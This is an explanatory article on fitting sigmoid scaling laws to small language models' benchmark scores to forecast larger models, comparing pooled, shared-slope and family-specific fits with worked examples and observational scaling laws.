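# Sigmoid scaling laws for benchmark performance, fitted on small models

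## Predicting a benchmark score before the model is trained

A sigmoid scaling law is a formula that predicts a language model's score on a test from the amount of computation used to train it. The formula traces an S-shaped curve in which scores start near the guessing level, rise with more computation, and flatten towards the top. Researchers fit the curve to scores from small models, then use it to predict the score of a large model before training it.

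A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from dozens of subjects, and GSM8K of grade-school maths problems. A model's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical problem, which is to estimate the MMLU score of a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) from the scores of smaller models in the same family. A model family is a set of models that one developer built with the same recipe at several sizes, such as Meta's Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

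Predicting a benchmark score before training can save developers money. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5× a year. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and basic research. An accurate forecast helps a developer save on both research and final training runs, since it can settle more questions on small models and call off a large run if the predicted score is disappointing.

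### Counting training compute

Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. Researchers usually estimate it as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter is used in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, or about four more.

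Training compute is estimated from a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. Alibaba trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens each, so *UberWeb* (2026) lists them at 3.7 × 10²³, 8.6 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network on any one token, the convention is to count only the active parameters, which for Trinity Large are 13 billion out of 400 billion.

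Denain and Wu convert training FLOPs into dollars by dividing by the number one chip performs in an hour and multiplying by the chip's hourly rent. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, both within their assumed ranges, training the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model costs about $0.8 million and the 8-billion one about $3.9 million. A hypothetical 70-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the same data would cost around $34 million, so its score is the one we would like to know before training.

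The factor of 6 is an approximation, but it works well enough for ordinary language models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable scaling law from each. The approximation is less reliable for other architectures. In *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a method that relied on it failed to predict the best size for CLIP, a model that pairs images with text.

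### Why loss is easier to predict than accuracy

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, and developers track its loss. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is zero if every prediction is perfect, and it has no upper limit.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a power law, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. When compute was spent in the best way, loss was proportional to C^−0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.89, and it does so whether the starting point is a tiny model or a large one. On a plot with logarithmic axes the relationship is a straight line, and a straight line is easy to extend. (The version in common use today adds a constant, for the part of text that no model can predict.)

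Getting a clean scaling law from small models takes careful tuning, because they are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. A badly tuned model falls off the line that better-tuned ones follow. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters under many combinations of settings. They saw no scaling law with 4 combinations per model size, but got an accurate one with 256.

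Loss can be any positive number, and lower is better, whereas a benchmark score lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Multiple-choice tests narrow the range further, because a model that guesses at random among four options still gets 25% on average.

A straight line fitted to rising benchmark scores eventually crosses 100%. A power law in compute that levels off towards a ceiling fails for a different reason, which *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) explains. Such a curve is steepest at the start and then flattens, but the paper's scores on ARC-Easy (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the sentence that best continues a scene) curve upwards at low compute and flatten only later.

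A curve of the wrong shape can badly mispredict a score that has a ceiling. The clearest example is in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which followed a single model through 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards correct answers. A power law fitted to the stretch from 1,500 to 50,000 hours predicted that the success rate would climb towards 100%, but the actual rate levelled off near 65%. A sigmoid fitted to the same stretch put the ceiling at 64.5%. When everything before 5,000 hours was left out, the power law's ceiling dropped to 74% and the sigmoid's stayed the same. This was one model training for longer, so it doesn't show that small models predict large ones.

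### The sigmoid, the logit and the general law

The sigmoid, also called the logistic function, is

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function turns any number z into one between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.95 at z = 3 and about 0.05 at z = −3. Its inverse, the logit, ln(p/(1−p)), takes a proportion back to the unbounded scale and so turns the S-curve into a straight line. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) notes that the logit spreads apart scores that crowd together near 0 and 100. On the logit scale, going from 98% to 99% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 60%.

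Maia Polo and colleagues write the law that most of this literature uses, in one variant or another, as

score = γ + (1 − γ) · σ(α + β log C).

The floor γ is the score expected from random guessing. For a multiple-choice test it is usually 1 divided by the number of options, and for a test with free-form answers it is zero. The intercept α shifts the curve along the compute axis, so a family with a higher α reaches any given score with less compute. The slope β sets how steeply the curve rises. The midpoint, halfway between floor and ceiling, falls where log C = −α/β.

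A hypothetical four-option benchmark might have γ = 0.25, α = −34.5 and β = 1.5 for each tenfold increase in compute (so the logarithm is to base 10).

| Training compute (FLOPs) | α + β log C | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | −3.0 | 28.6% |
| 10²² | −1.5 | 38.7% |
| 10²³ | 0 | 62.5% |
| 10²⁴ | 1.5 | 86.3% |
| 10²⁵ | 3.0 | 96.4% |

The values in the middle column rise in equal steps, but the scores don't. A straight line through the first two scores would predict 59% at 10²⁴ FLOPs, which is 27 points too low. A line through the second and third would predict 110% at 10²⁵.

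Compute enters as a logarithm because progress comes from multiplying compute, and a logarithm turns equal multiples into equal steps. Near the top of the curve, the share of wrong answers is approximately proportional to C^−β (if the law uses natural logarithms), so the error falls along a power law much as the loss does. Khatri and colleagues derive the same limit for their version of the curve. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) estimates that if halving the error rate requires halving the loss, it takes roughly 90 times the compute, at the rate measured in the 2022 Chinchilla study of how best to divide compute between parameters and data.

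The sigmoid is used mostly because it fits, and none of this proves that the curve must be one. A benchmark score is an average over many questions, each of which may become solvable at a different scale, and many other functions are also S-shaped. Krajewski and colleagues use one in which −log(accuracy) falls as a power law in compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared the sigmoid with a spline, a far more flexible curve made of short pieces, on frontier models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The results were largely similar.

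The law's ceiling of 100% is a weaker assumption, because some benchmarks contain ambiguous questions or wrong answers in the key, which more compute can't fix. *Universal scaling law* (2026) therefore fits HellaSwag with a floor of 25% and an adjustable ceiling. The adjustable ceiling is more realistic, but it adds a parameter that small models' scores barely constrain, since none of those scores is close to the ceiling.

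### Fitting the curve and checking the forecast

Fitting the law means choosing the α and β that bring the curve closest to the observed scores. If the floor γ is fixed in advance, researchers can convert each score to ln((score − γ)/(1 − score)), which is the logit corrected for guessing, plot it against log C and draw the best straight line, whose slope is β and intercept is α. In practice, many researchers use a computer to fit the curve to the raw scores instead, because the corrected logit is undefined for a model that scores at or below the guessing level. Maia Polo and colleagues minimise the Huber loss, a measure of misfit that squares small gaps but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, which limits the effect of a single outlying score.

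Two models are enough to determine α and β, but a fit to only two leaves no data to check it against. Model families are rarely much larger. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) note in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that such fits often use three to five models.

The problem gets worse near the floor, where small models tend to score. Suppose the invented benchmark has 1,000 questions and only the models at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs exist. Chance in the choice of questions moves the smaller model's score of 28.6% by about 1.4 points either way. If that model gets 27.1%, the fitted slope rises from 1.5 to 2.0 and the forecast for 10²⁴ FLOPs from 86% to 95%. If it gets 30.0%, the slope drops to 1.1 and the forecast to roughly 77%, so a difference of three points in the smaller model's score changes the forecast by about 18 points.

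Researchers reduce these prediction errors in a few ways. Krajewski and colleagues discard any run that scores less than 5 points above chance, and they estimate chance by averaging the scores of ten tiny models instead of calculating it from the number of answer options. Researchers can also fit several model families with a shared slope or intercept, so that they estimate the shared value from more models.

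Predicting the score of a model larger than any in the fit is extrapolation, which needs a separate test because a curve that passes through every known point can still miss the next one. Researchers usually test it by holding out the larger models with known scores, fitting the law to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the held-out scores. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, refits its curve on only the smallest members of a family and checks it against the larger ones.

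The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between predicted and actual scores, ignoring its direction. If a law predicts 62%, 71% and 80% and the models get 60%, 74% and 81%, the gaps are 2, 3 and 1, and the MAE is 2 percentage points. A small error in points can be a large percentage of a low score. On LBPP, a coding benchmark where scores are low, Krajewski and colleagues' predictions were off by only 1.5 points on average, but that was 13% of the actual score.

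A forecast's accuracy also depends on how far it extrapolates. Those researchers fitted their curve to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted held-out runs at most 6.7 times larger. The mean absolute error averaged 2.0 points over twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters on the same data takes nearly nine times the compute, so even this good result doesn't cover a forecast that a developer might want.

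An error of 2 points also means little without knowing how well a simpler method would have done. If every held-out model scores between 68% and 72%, guessing 70% each time gives an MAE of 2 points or less. A new method should therefore be compared with a baseline, a simple predictor that uses the same small models to forecast the same held-out ones. The new method's added complexity is justified only if it predicts more accurately than the baseline.

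Krajewski and colleagues ran such a comparison between their two-parameter curve and the broken neural scaling law, which has six parameters. The two-parameter curve had the lower average error, 2.0 points against 2.5. But each curve was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the difference in averages is little help in choosing a curve for a particular benchmark.

The sigmoid in log C is the natural baseline for studies that predict benchmark scores from compute. Its strength depends on whether α and β are shared across model families or fitted separately for each, so a method that beats the weakest version may still do worse than a stronger one.

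## One curve for all model families

The simplest way to fit the sigmoid to many models is to ignore who built them. David Owen did so in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), which took public models from different families and gave each benchmark a single curve, with one intercept and one slope for all of them. This is the pooled law. In the form Kearns gives for it, a model trained with C operations gets

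score = σ(α + β log C).

Nothing in the formula refers to the family, so two models with equal training compute get equal predicted scores.

Pooling model families gives the curve far more data. A pooled curve could use all 77 models that Ruan and colleagues collected from 21 families, which average fewer than four models each. Pooling also lets a developer that has never trained a model make a forecast, because the only input is the planned compute.

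However, families differ in the scores they reach at the same compute C, since one developer may filter its training text better and another may have a better architecture. Ruan and colleagues note that Owen pooled models despite these differences. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, argue that a single global curve is inadequate for the families and benchmarks that now exist. They also point out that Owen's law gives only a point prediction, with no range around it. Maia Polo and colleagues describe a trade-off: Owen's law is less accurate because it ignores the family, but it applies more generally.

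### How much the families share

Two common laws let families differ. The shared-slope law gives each family its own intercept on each benchmark but keeps one slope for all families. The family-specific law also gives each family its own slope. The table lists the number of parameters for J benchmarks and F families, with the floor fixed in advance. The example uses 12 benchmarks and 30 families, as in Maia Polo and colleagues' data, and assumes that every family has scores on every benchmark.

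| Law | Parameters | With J = 12, F = 30 | Small models needed from a new family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 2J | 24 | none |
| Shared-slope | J(F + 1) | 372 | one |
| Family-specific | 2JF | 720 | two |

Fitting the floor as well adds one parameter per benchmark to each law. Maia Polo and colleagues count 12(F + 3) parameters for the shared-slope law on 12 benchmarks, two more per benchmark than in the table. The two extra parameters would match a fitted floor and a general offset added to every family's intercept. The offset is redundant, because raising it by 1 and lowering every intercept by 1 leaves the predictions unchanged.

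A shared slope is a strong assumption about how recipes differ. If families A and B have the same β, then B's curve is A's curve moved along the compute axis. At every scale, A needs e^((α_B − α_A)/β) times as much compute as B to match its performance, with compute measured in natural logarithms in the fit. If B needs a tenth of A's compute to reach 40%, it also needs a tenth to reach 80%. Maia Polo and colleagues, whose model also shares slopes, interpret the intercept as a family's efficiency at turning compute into performance. They expect it to account for everything particular to the recipe, such as data quality and post-training.

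With family-specific slopes, the curves can cross, so a recipe that trails at small scale may overtake its rivals later. Ruan and colleagues write this law as

logit(error) = α_f + β_f log C,

where f stands for the family. They predict the error instead of the score, but since 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), this only reverses the signs of α and β. They note that these coefficients are hard to fit on so few models per family, and that the resulting forecast is valid only for the recipe that the family used. Cai and colleagues add that so many separate coefficients are hard to interpret and predict poorly.

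Public data often include too few models per family to fit a family-specific law. Cai and colleagues use 215 models from 146 families, taken from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of submitted open models based on the same tests. At least 77 of those families therefore have only one model in the data, and one model can't determine both an intercept and a slope.

Part of this scarcity comes from how researchers define a family. Cai and colleagues treat Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct (the same models after further training to follow instructions) as two families, because the effect of that training is hard to predict. Maia Polo and colleagues do the same, which raises their count from 30 families to 53. The stricter definition makes it more plausible that one intercept fits a whole family, but it leaves fewer models in each family.

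Owen also addressed a different problem from Ruan and colleagues. Owen's law predicts the performance of an untrained model without using information about its family. Ruan and colleagues mostly use an existing large model's scores on some benchmarks to predict its scores on others. Maia Polo and colleagues wanted to predict an untrained model's performance using information about its family, so they adapted both approaches as baselines.

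The names of those baselines are easy to misread. "FLOPs (shared intercept)" is the pooled law, which has a common slope and a common intercept, and plain "FLOPs" is the shared-slope law, but elsewhere the same paper calls Owen's law "the FLOPs model". Anyone comparing published errors has to check whether the baseline had a separate intercept for each family, because a method that beats the pooled law may still do worse than the shared-slope law.

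The design of a test also limits which laws it can compare. In their first set of experiments, Maia Polo and colleagues included only the smallest model of the target family in the data used for fitting. That is enough to fit the shared-slope law but not the family-specific one. In a second set, they included the two smallest models so that they could compare all three laws.

### Fitting the law step by step

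The first choice is the floor, which for most tests is the guessing rate. When a benchmark mixes questions with different numbers of options, Maia Polo and colleagues average the guessing rates, weighted by the number of questions. One example is BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Kearns lists 19 of them, with 2 to 19 options each. Weighting by questions gives a floor of about 27%, whereas a plain average over the tasks would give about 30%.

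For TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Maia Polo and colleagues set the curve's lower limit at the first percentile of scores on the whole leaderboard, rather than basing it on the number of answer options.

The linear predictor is the part of the formula inside the sigmoid. For the pooled law, it is α + β log C. For the shared-slope law, it is α_f + β log C. The input data for fitting the shared-slope law have a column of log C and one column for each family, containing 1 for that family's models and 0 for all others. The coefficient on a family's column is its intercept, α_f. The family-specific law also multiplies each family column by log C, which gives each family its own slope.

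The next step is to fit the coefficients to all the models at once. A least-squares line through the corrected logits is quick to compute and has an exact solution, but it gives low scores a lot of influence. With a floor of 25%, raising a score from 26% to 27% changes the corrected logit about 13 times as much as raising it from 62% to 63%.

Fitting the raw scores avoids that imbalance. Maia Polo and colleagues set the boundary between small and large errors in their Huber loss at 0.01, or one percentage point. A 10-point error adds 19 times as much to the loss as a 1-point error, compared with 100 times under least squares. Because nearly all errors exceed one point, the fitted curve runs close to the median score at each level of compute instead of the mean.

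Once the coefficients are known, putting the planned compute into the formula gives the forecast. Under the shared-slope law, fitting a family not in the original fit takes only one model from that family, because the slope is already known. The family's intercept is that model's corrected logit minus β log C.

The fit has a unique solution only if the data can separate the coefficients. For the pooled law, any two models with different compute are enough. The shared-slope law requires at least one family with two levels of compute, but a single model is enough for every other family. The family-specific law requires two levels of compute in every family. Maia Polo and colleagues require a general version of this condition for their own model, in which no column of inputs can be a combination of the others.

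### A worked example with two families

Suppose we test three models on a benchmark whose questions each have four options, so random guessing sets a floor of 25%. All the numbers here are invented. Family A has a small model and one trained with ten times the compute. Family B has one model, trained with the same compute as Family A's small one.

| Model | Compute | Score | Corrected logit |
|---|---|---|---|
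| A, small | C | 40% | −1.39 |
| A, large | 10C | 55% | −0.41 |
| B, small | C | 55% | −0.41 |

The task is to predict B's score at 10^1.5 times its current compute (about 32 times), using a straight line on the logit scale.

The shared-slope law takes its slope from A, the only family with two models. A's logit rises by 0.98 for a tenfold increase in compute. B's logit starts at −0.41 and rises by 1.5 × 0.98 = 1.47, to 1.07. The sigmoid of 1.07 is 0.744, so the forecast is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.744, or about 81%.

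The pooled law fits one line to all three points. The two logits at the lower compute average −0.90, and the only logit at the higher compute is A's −0.41. The least-squares line passes through both values, so it rises by only 0.49 for each tenfold increase in compute. One and a half tenfold steps above the lower compute, the line gives a logit of −0.16, or a score of about 60%. Fitting the raw scores by least squares gives 59%, so the logit scale doesn't explain the low forecast.

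The family-specific law has no unique solution, because infinitely many lines pass through B's single point. A slope of 0.5 would predict 69% and a slope of 1.5 would predict 90%, and both fit the data equally well.

Pooling halved the slope because the two families had different ranges of compute. The stronger family, B, makes up half of the models at the lower compute and none of them at the higher. The pooled slope therefore combines the gain from more compute with the loss of B's better recipe. B's advantage is 0.98 on the logit scale, and losing half of it reduces the slope from its true value of 0.98 to 0.49.

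Pooling can also make the slope too steep. If B's only model had been trained at 10C, with the same advantage over A, it would have scored 73%. The better recipe would then have appeared only at the higher compute, and the pooled slope would have been 1.47, about 50% steeper than either family's own curve. Real collections of models can contain both patterns, since some efficient recent models are smaller than older ones and others come from the largest training runs yet.

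If both families had models at both levels of compute, the pooled slope would be correct, but the intercept would still be an average of the two families' intercepts. The forecast for B would be 73%, about 8 points too low, and the same curve would be about 9 points too high for A. More models of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because the formula has no term for B being better than A.

The shared-slope forecast of 81% looks better, but we can't test it with these data, because fitting three parameters to three models leaves no observation to spare. The forecast is right only if B improves as steeply as A does, and checking that would require a larger B model held out of the fit.

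### Moving the floor and the ceiling

The choice of curve can matter as much as the choice of what model families share. According to Maia Polo and colleagues, Owen's best-performing versions either set the floor to zero or added an offset that has a similar effect. Kearns describes the offset version for BBH tasks, with parameter count in place of compute. It subtracts the guessing rate from each score, fits a sigmoid, and then adds back the guessing rate plus a fitted constant. The offset raises the whole curve, including the top, so if the constant is zero and the guessing rate is 25%, the curve levels off at 125%.

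Kearns prefers the form that scales the sigmoid to run between the floor and 100%. It comes from item response theory, the statistics behind educational testing, where it gives the chance that a person of a given ability answers a multiple-choice question correctly. Applying it to a whole benchmark requires the simplifying assumption that all the questions are equally difficult. The expected share of correct answers then equals the chance of getting any one question right.

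Researchers can also fit the floor and the ceiling to the data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* does both with the curve

score = y₀ + L · σ(a + β log₁₀ C).

Here y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L is the ceiling. The slope can't be negative and the ceiling can't exceed 100%, so the curve never falls or leaves the possible range. As in Owen's law, one curve covers all model families, but this one traces the best scores at each level of compute instead of the typical ones.

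The next table uses the three invented scores to show how much these choices matter. Each curve in it has a shared slope and passes exactly through all three points.

| Curve | Forecast for B |
|---|---|
| Floor 25%, ceiling 100% | 81% |
| Floor 0%, ceiling 100% | 75% |
| Floor 25%, ceiling 80% | 73% |
| Offset: floor 25%, ceiling 125% | 87% |
| Straight line in log C, no sigmoid | 78% |

The forecasts span 14 points, and the fit gives no reason to prefer any of them. A fixed floor is the easiest choice to defend, because the number of answer options is known before training. Fitting a ceiling requires some scores near the top, which a few strong families can supply in a pooled fit. This is one advantage of pooling, even for researchers who want separate intercepts.

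### Entering size and data separately

All of the curves so far treat compute as the only input besides the family. A model with 1 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens gets the same forecast as one with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. Maia Polo and colleagues relax this by entering the parameter count s and the number of tokens t separately:

α_f + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ log s · log t.

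If β₁ = β₂ and β₃ = 0, this reduces to the law in compute, since log(6st) = log s + log t + log 6 and the intercept absorbs the constant log 6.

The last term, the interaction, lets the benefit of extra parameters depend on how much data the model saw. Maia Polo and colleagues motivate it with plots of BBH and MMLU-PRO, a harder version of MMLU. Within a family, the corrected scores rise roughly in a straight line with log s, but the slope varies between families. The line is almost flat for Pythia, which was trained on relatively little data, and steep for Qwen2, which was trained on much more. They add that the pattern doesn't always hold.

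With the interaction, the slope in log s is β₁ + β₃ log t, so families trained on different amounts of data have different slopes even though they share the same three coefficients. This recovers some of the flexibility of the family-specific law by adding two parameters per benchmark, and a new family still needs only one model.

With family intercepts, β₂ can be separated from differences in efficiency only if some families include models trained on different amounts of data. The three Qwen3 models mentioned earlier were all trained on 36 trillion tokens, so log t is constant within that family and the intercept absorbs its effect. The pooled law has no family intercepts, so it can use differences in token counts between families, but its estimate of β₂ may then include improvements that came from a better recipe.

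### A power law on the logit

*Universal scaling law* (November 2026) keeps the corrected logit but fits it with a power law in compute, where the ordinary sigmoid law uses a straight line in log C. The paper compares the two fits on HellaSwag scores from its own series of mixture-of-experts models, all trained with one recipe and a fixed number of tokens per parameter. It describes the two fits as similar.

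The similarity is unsurprising, because the two forms overlap mathematically. Take a power law with an added constant, the form that the same paper uses for loss, and write it as

logit = a + b · (C^k − 1)/k.

As k approaches zero, (C^k − 1)/k approaches ln C, and the law becomes the ordinary sigmoid law. When k is close to zero, the two laws are hard to tell apart over a limited range of compute, but they diverge beyond it. If k is negative, the logit levels off as compute grows, so the score has a ceiling below 100% without a separate parameter for it. For example, if the logit levels off at 3, the ceiling on a four-option test is 96%.

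All the models in that comparison shared a recipe, so it doesn't test pooling across families. Changing the curve's shape doesn't solve the pooling problem, because any formula with compute as its only input gives A and B the same forecast.

### Equal fits, different forecasts

Reinforcement learning provides real data on what happens when two curves fit equally well. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compare a sigmoid with a straight line in log C. Their sigmoid comes from Khatri and colleagues:

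R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

This is the sigmoid of the general law in different notation. R₀ is the floor, A is the ceiling, B is the slope, and the intercept is −B ln C_mid, where C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. The straight line, also called the log-linear law, has no ceiling and rises by the same number of points every time compute doubles.

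Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 maths problems and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding ones. They fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued each run to step 350, by which point it had used nearly twice the compute. Over the fitted range, both curves had an average R² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit) and were often nearly indistinguishable.

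The middle of a sigmoid is almost straight, so the two laws agree there. The tangent at the midpoint differs from the curve by less than 2% of the total gain while the model goes from 27% to 73% of that gain. When the model has made 88% of the gain, the tangent is already at 100%. Cheng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which both laws are good approximations over a limited stretch of training. A good fit to such a stretch is therefore weak evidence for either law.

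The maths-only model then followed the straight line more closely than the sigmoid. The model trained on maths and code levelled off, and the sigmoid better predicted its late scores on two maths benchmarks, on a planning benchmark and on average, while the straight line overestimated them by a growing margin. Forecasts were more accurate for maths, the main subject of the training, than for coding and planning.

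Like the 100,000-hour run described earlier, these runs don't test a curve across model sizes. But the two forecasts diverged before compute had doubled, whereas the invented forecast for family B covered a factor of 32.

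## Observational scaling laws: replacing compute with measured capability

The pooled law ignores the differences between model families, and a family-specific law is usually fitted to only three to five models. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by keeping the S-curve but replacing its input, compute, with a measure of capability calculated from each model's scores on standard benchmarks. They called the result an observational scaling law because it can be fitted to existing models without training new ones.

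Their test of family-specific laws shows why they wanted more data. They fitted laws to Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family (seven models) and Meta's OPT family (eight) on two tasks each, and each family gave an accurate forecast on only one of its two tasks. For Qwen1.5, the root mean squared error on larger models was 2 points for unscrambling words but 7 points for answering questions in Persian. This measure is the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and actual scores. It is never smaller than the mean absolute error and is more sensitive to a few large misses.

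### Capability between compute and score

Observational scaling laws split the path from compute to score into two steps. Each model has a capability S, which is a short list of numbers (three in most of the paper). Within family f, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ_f log C + ν_f.

The error rate on a task is then a sigmoid of capability:

logit(error) = β · S + α,

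where β · S is the weighted sum β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃. The coefficients θ_f and ν_f belong to the family, but β and α belong to the task and are the same for every family. In other words, families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but two models with the same capability get the same predicted score, whoever built them.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

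logit(error) = (β · θ_f) log C + (β · ν_f + α),

which is the family-specific law with slope β · θ_f and intercept β · ν_f + α. The slopes and intercepts are no longer free, though. Six numbers describe a family on every task, and four describe a task for every family. With the 12 benchmarks and 30 families of the earlier example, that makes 228 parameters instead of 720.

Forecasting a task score from capability requires fitting only the task's three weights and its intercept, because the family's coefficients drop out. Models from all families can contribute to that fit. Ruan and colleagues fitted accuracy instead of error, which reverses the signs. They also allowed a floor of up to 20%, but the fitted floor was zero in most experiments.

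### Extracting capability from a table of scores

To measure capability, Ruan and colleagues compiled scores on eight benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families. The benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, ARC-C (hard school science questions), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), XWinograd (a similar test in several languages) and HumanEval (short programming problems). All 77 were base models, meaning they had no further training to follow instructions.

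Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises such a table in a few numbers per model. After subtracting each benchmark's average, we can treat each model as a point in a space with eight dimensions, one per benchmark. The first component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. The second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. A model's value on a component is a weighted sum of its eight scores.

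The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance in the table, and the first three together explained about 97%. All the weights in the first were positive, from 0.55 for GSM8K and 0.45 for MMLU down to 0.08 for TruthfulQA, so Ruan and colleagues interpreted it as general capability. They read the second as reasoning, because its weights for maths and coding had the opposite sign to those for common-sense tests such as HellaSwag. The third was mostly HumanEval, with a weight of 0.83, so they called it programming.

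These labels are interpretations, and the weights depend partly on how the scores were prepared. Ruan and colleagues didn't rescale the benchmarks to have equal variance, so a test where scores vary widely between models, such as GSM8K, counts for more than a test where they vary little.

In the 12 families that the paper plots, capability as measured by the first component rose linearly with log compute, with an R² of 0.94 or higher, but the slopes varied greatly. Ten times the compute raised the component by 0.52 for Llama 2, equivalent to about 20 points on every benchmark, but only by 0.13 for OPT, or about 5 points.

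The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because the line for Llama 2 fits two parameters to only three models. A line also fits some single benchmarks nearly as well. The average R² within families was 0.97 for the first component and 0.96 for both ARC-C and Winogrande, but only 0.82 for GSM8K. The component's main advantage is that, as a weighted sum of all eight benchmarks, it distinguishes among small models as well as among large ones. Small models score at chance on MMLU, and large ones bunch together near the top of HellaSwag.

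The straight line must eventually fail, however, because each benchmark score stops at 100% and a weighted sum of them can't rise forever. Score floors may also explain part of the difference in slopes, since OPT's models all scored near the guessing level on MMLU and so gained little there.

### Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs

A capability of 0.6 means little by itself, so Ruan and colleagues translated it into compute. They defined a model's Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it on a task.

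The calculation starts with P = β · S + α, the quantity inside the fitted sigmoid. For the Llama 2 models, they fitted a straight line, P = w log C + b. Any other model's P can then be put into the same line and solved for compute:

log(equivalent C) = (P − b) / w.

The table applies this to GSM8K, using the coefficients and benchmark scores that Ruan and colleagues published. The models saw examples with written-out reasoning before answering, and the capability measure excludes GSM8K.

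| Model | Actual compute (FLOPs) | P | Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10²² | −1.64 | 8.0 × 10²² | 16% |
| BLOOM 176B | 3.9 × 10²³ | −2.32 | 3.7 × 10²² | 9% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1.7 × 10²³ | 0.05 | 5.4 × 10²³ | 51% |
| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10²² | 0.81 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 69% |

BLOOM, an early multilingual model, used more than four times as much compute as the smallest Llama 2 model but had less than half as much equivalent compute. Microsoft's Phi-2, by contrast, had equivalent compute 56 times its actual compute. Part of that gap arises because Phi-2 was trained partly on text generated by other models, and the actual figure leaves out the compute used to generate it. The pooled law would rank these four models by the second column, which puts BLOOM first and Phi-2 last.

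Equivalent compute depends on the task, because each task weights the components differently. On two-digit multiplication, the same calculation puts Phi-2 at 2.7 × 10²³ FLOPs, about a fifth of its figure for GSM8K. The conversion does not change the forecast, since it only relabels the horizontal axis.

### From small models to large ones

In their main tests, Ruan and colleagues checked whether a curve fitted to small models could predict the scores of larger ones. They fitted the curve to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and held out the other 30. They also calculated the components from only those 47 models, so that the held-out models couldn't influence the components.

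They began with four tasks that Wei, Tay and colleagues had called emergent in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). A task is emergent if small models fail at it and larger ones seem to succeed suddenly. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of Llama 2 7B's compute, because many models below the original cutoff already scored almost perfectly. They also removed GSM8K from the capability measure.

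The baseline was the pooled law. The next table gives both methods' errors on the held-out models, converted from the mean squared errors in the paper. It includes GSM8K and BBH with and without chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt show the reasoning as well as the answer.

| Task | Pooled law (points) | Observational law (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 5 |
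| Persian questions | 10 | 4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 27 | 13 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33 | 11 |
| GSM8K, no reasoning | 6 | 3 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 19 | 7 |
| BBH, no reasoning | 8 | 5 |
| BBH, chain of thought | 6 | 10 |

The observational law was more accurate on seven of the eight, often by a factor of two or more. Parameter count was a far worse input than either, with an error of 72 points on subtraction.

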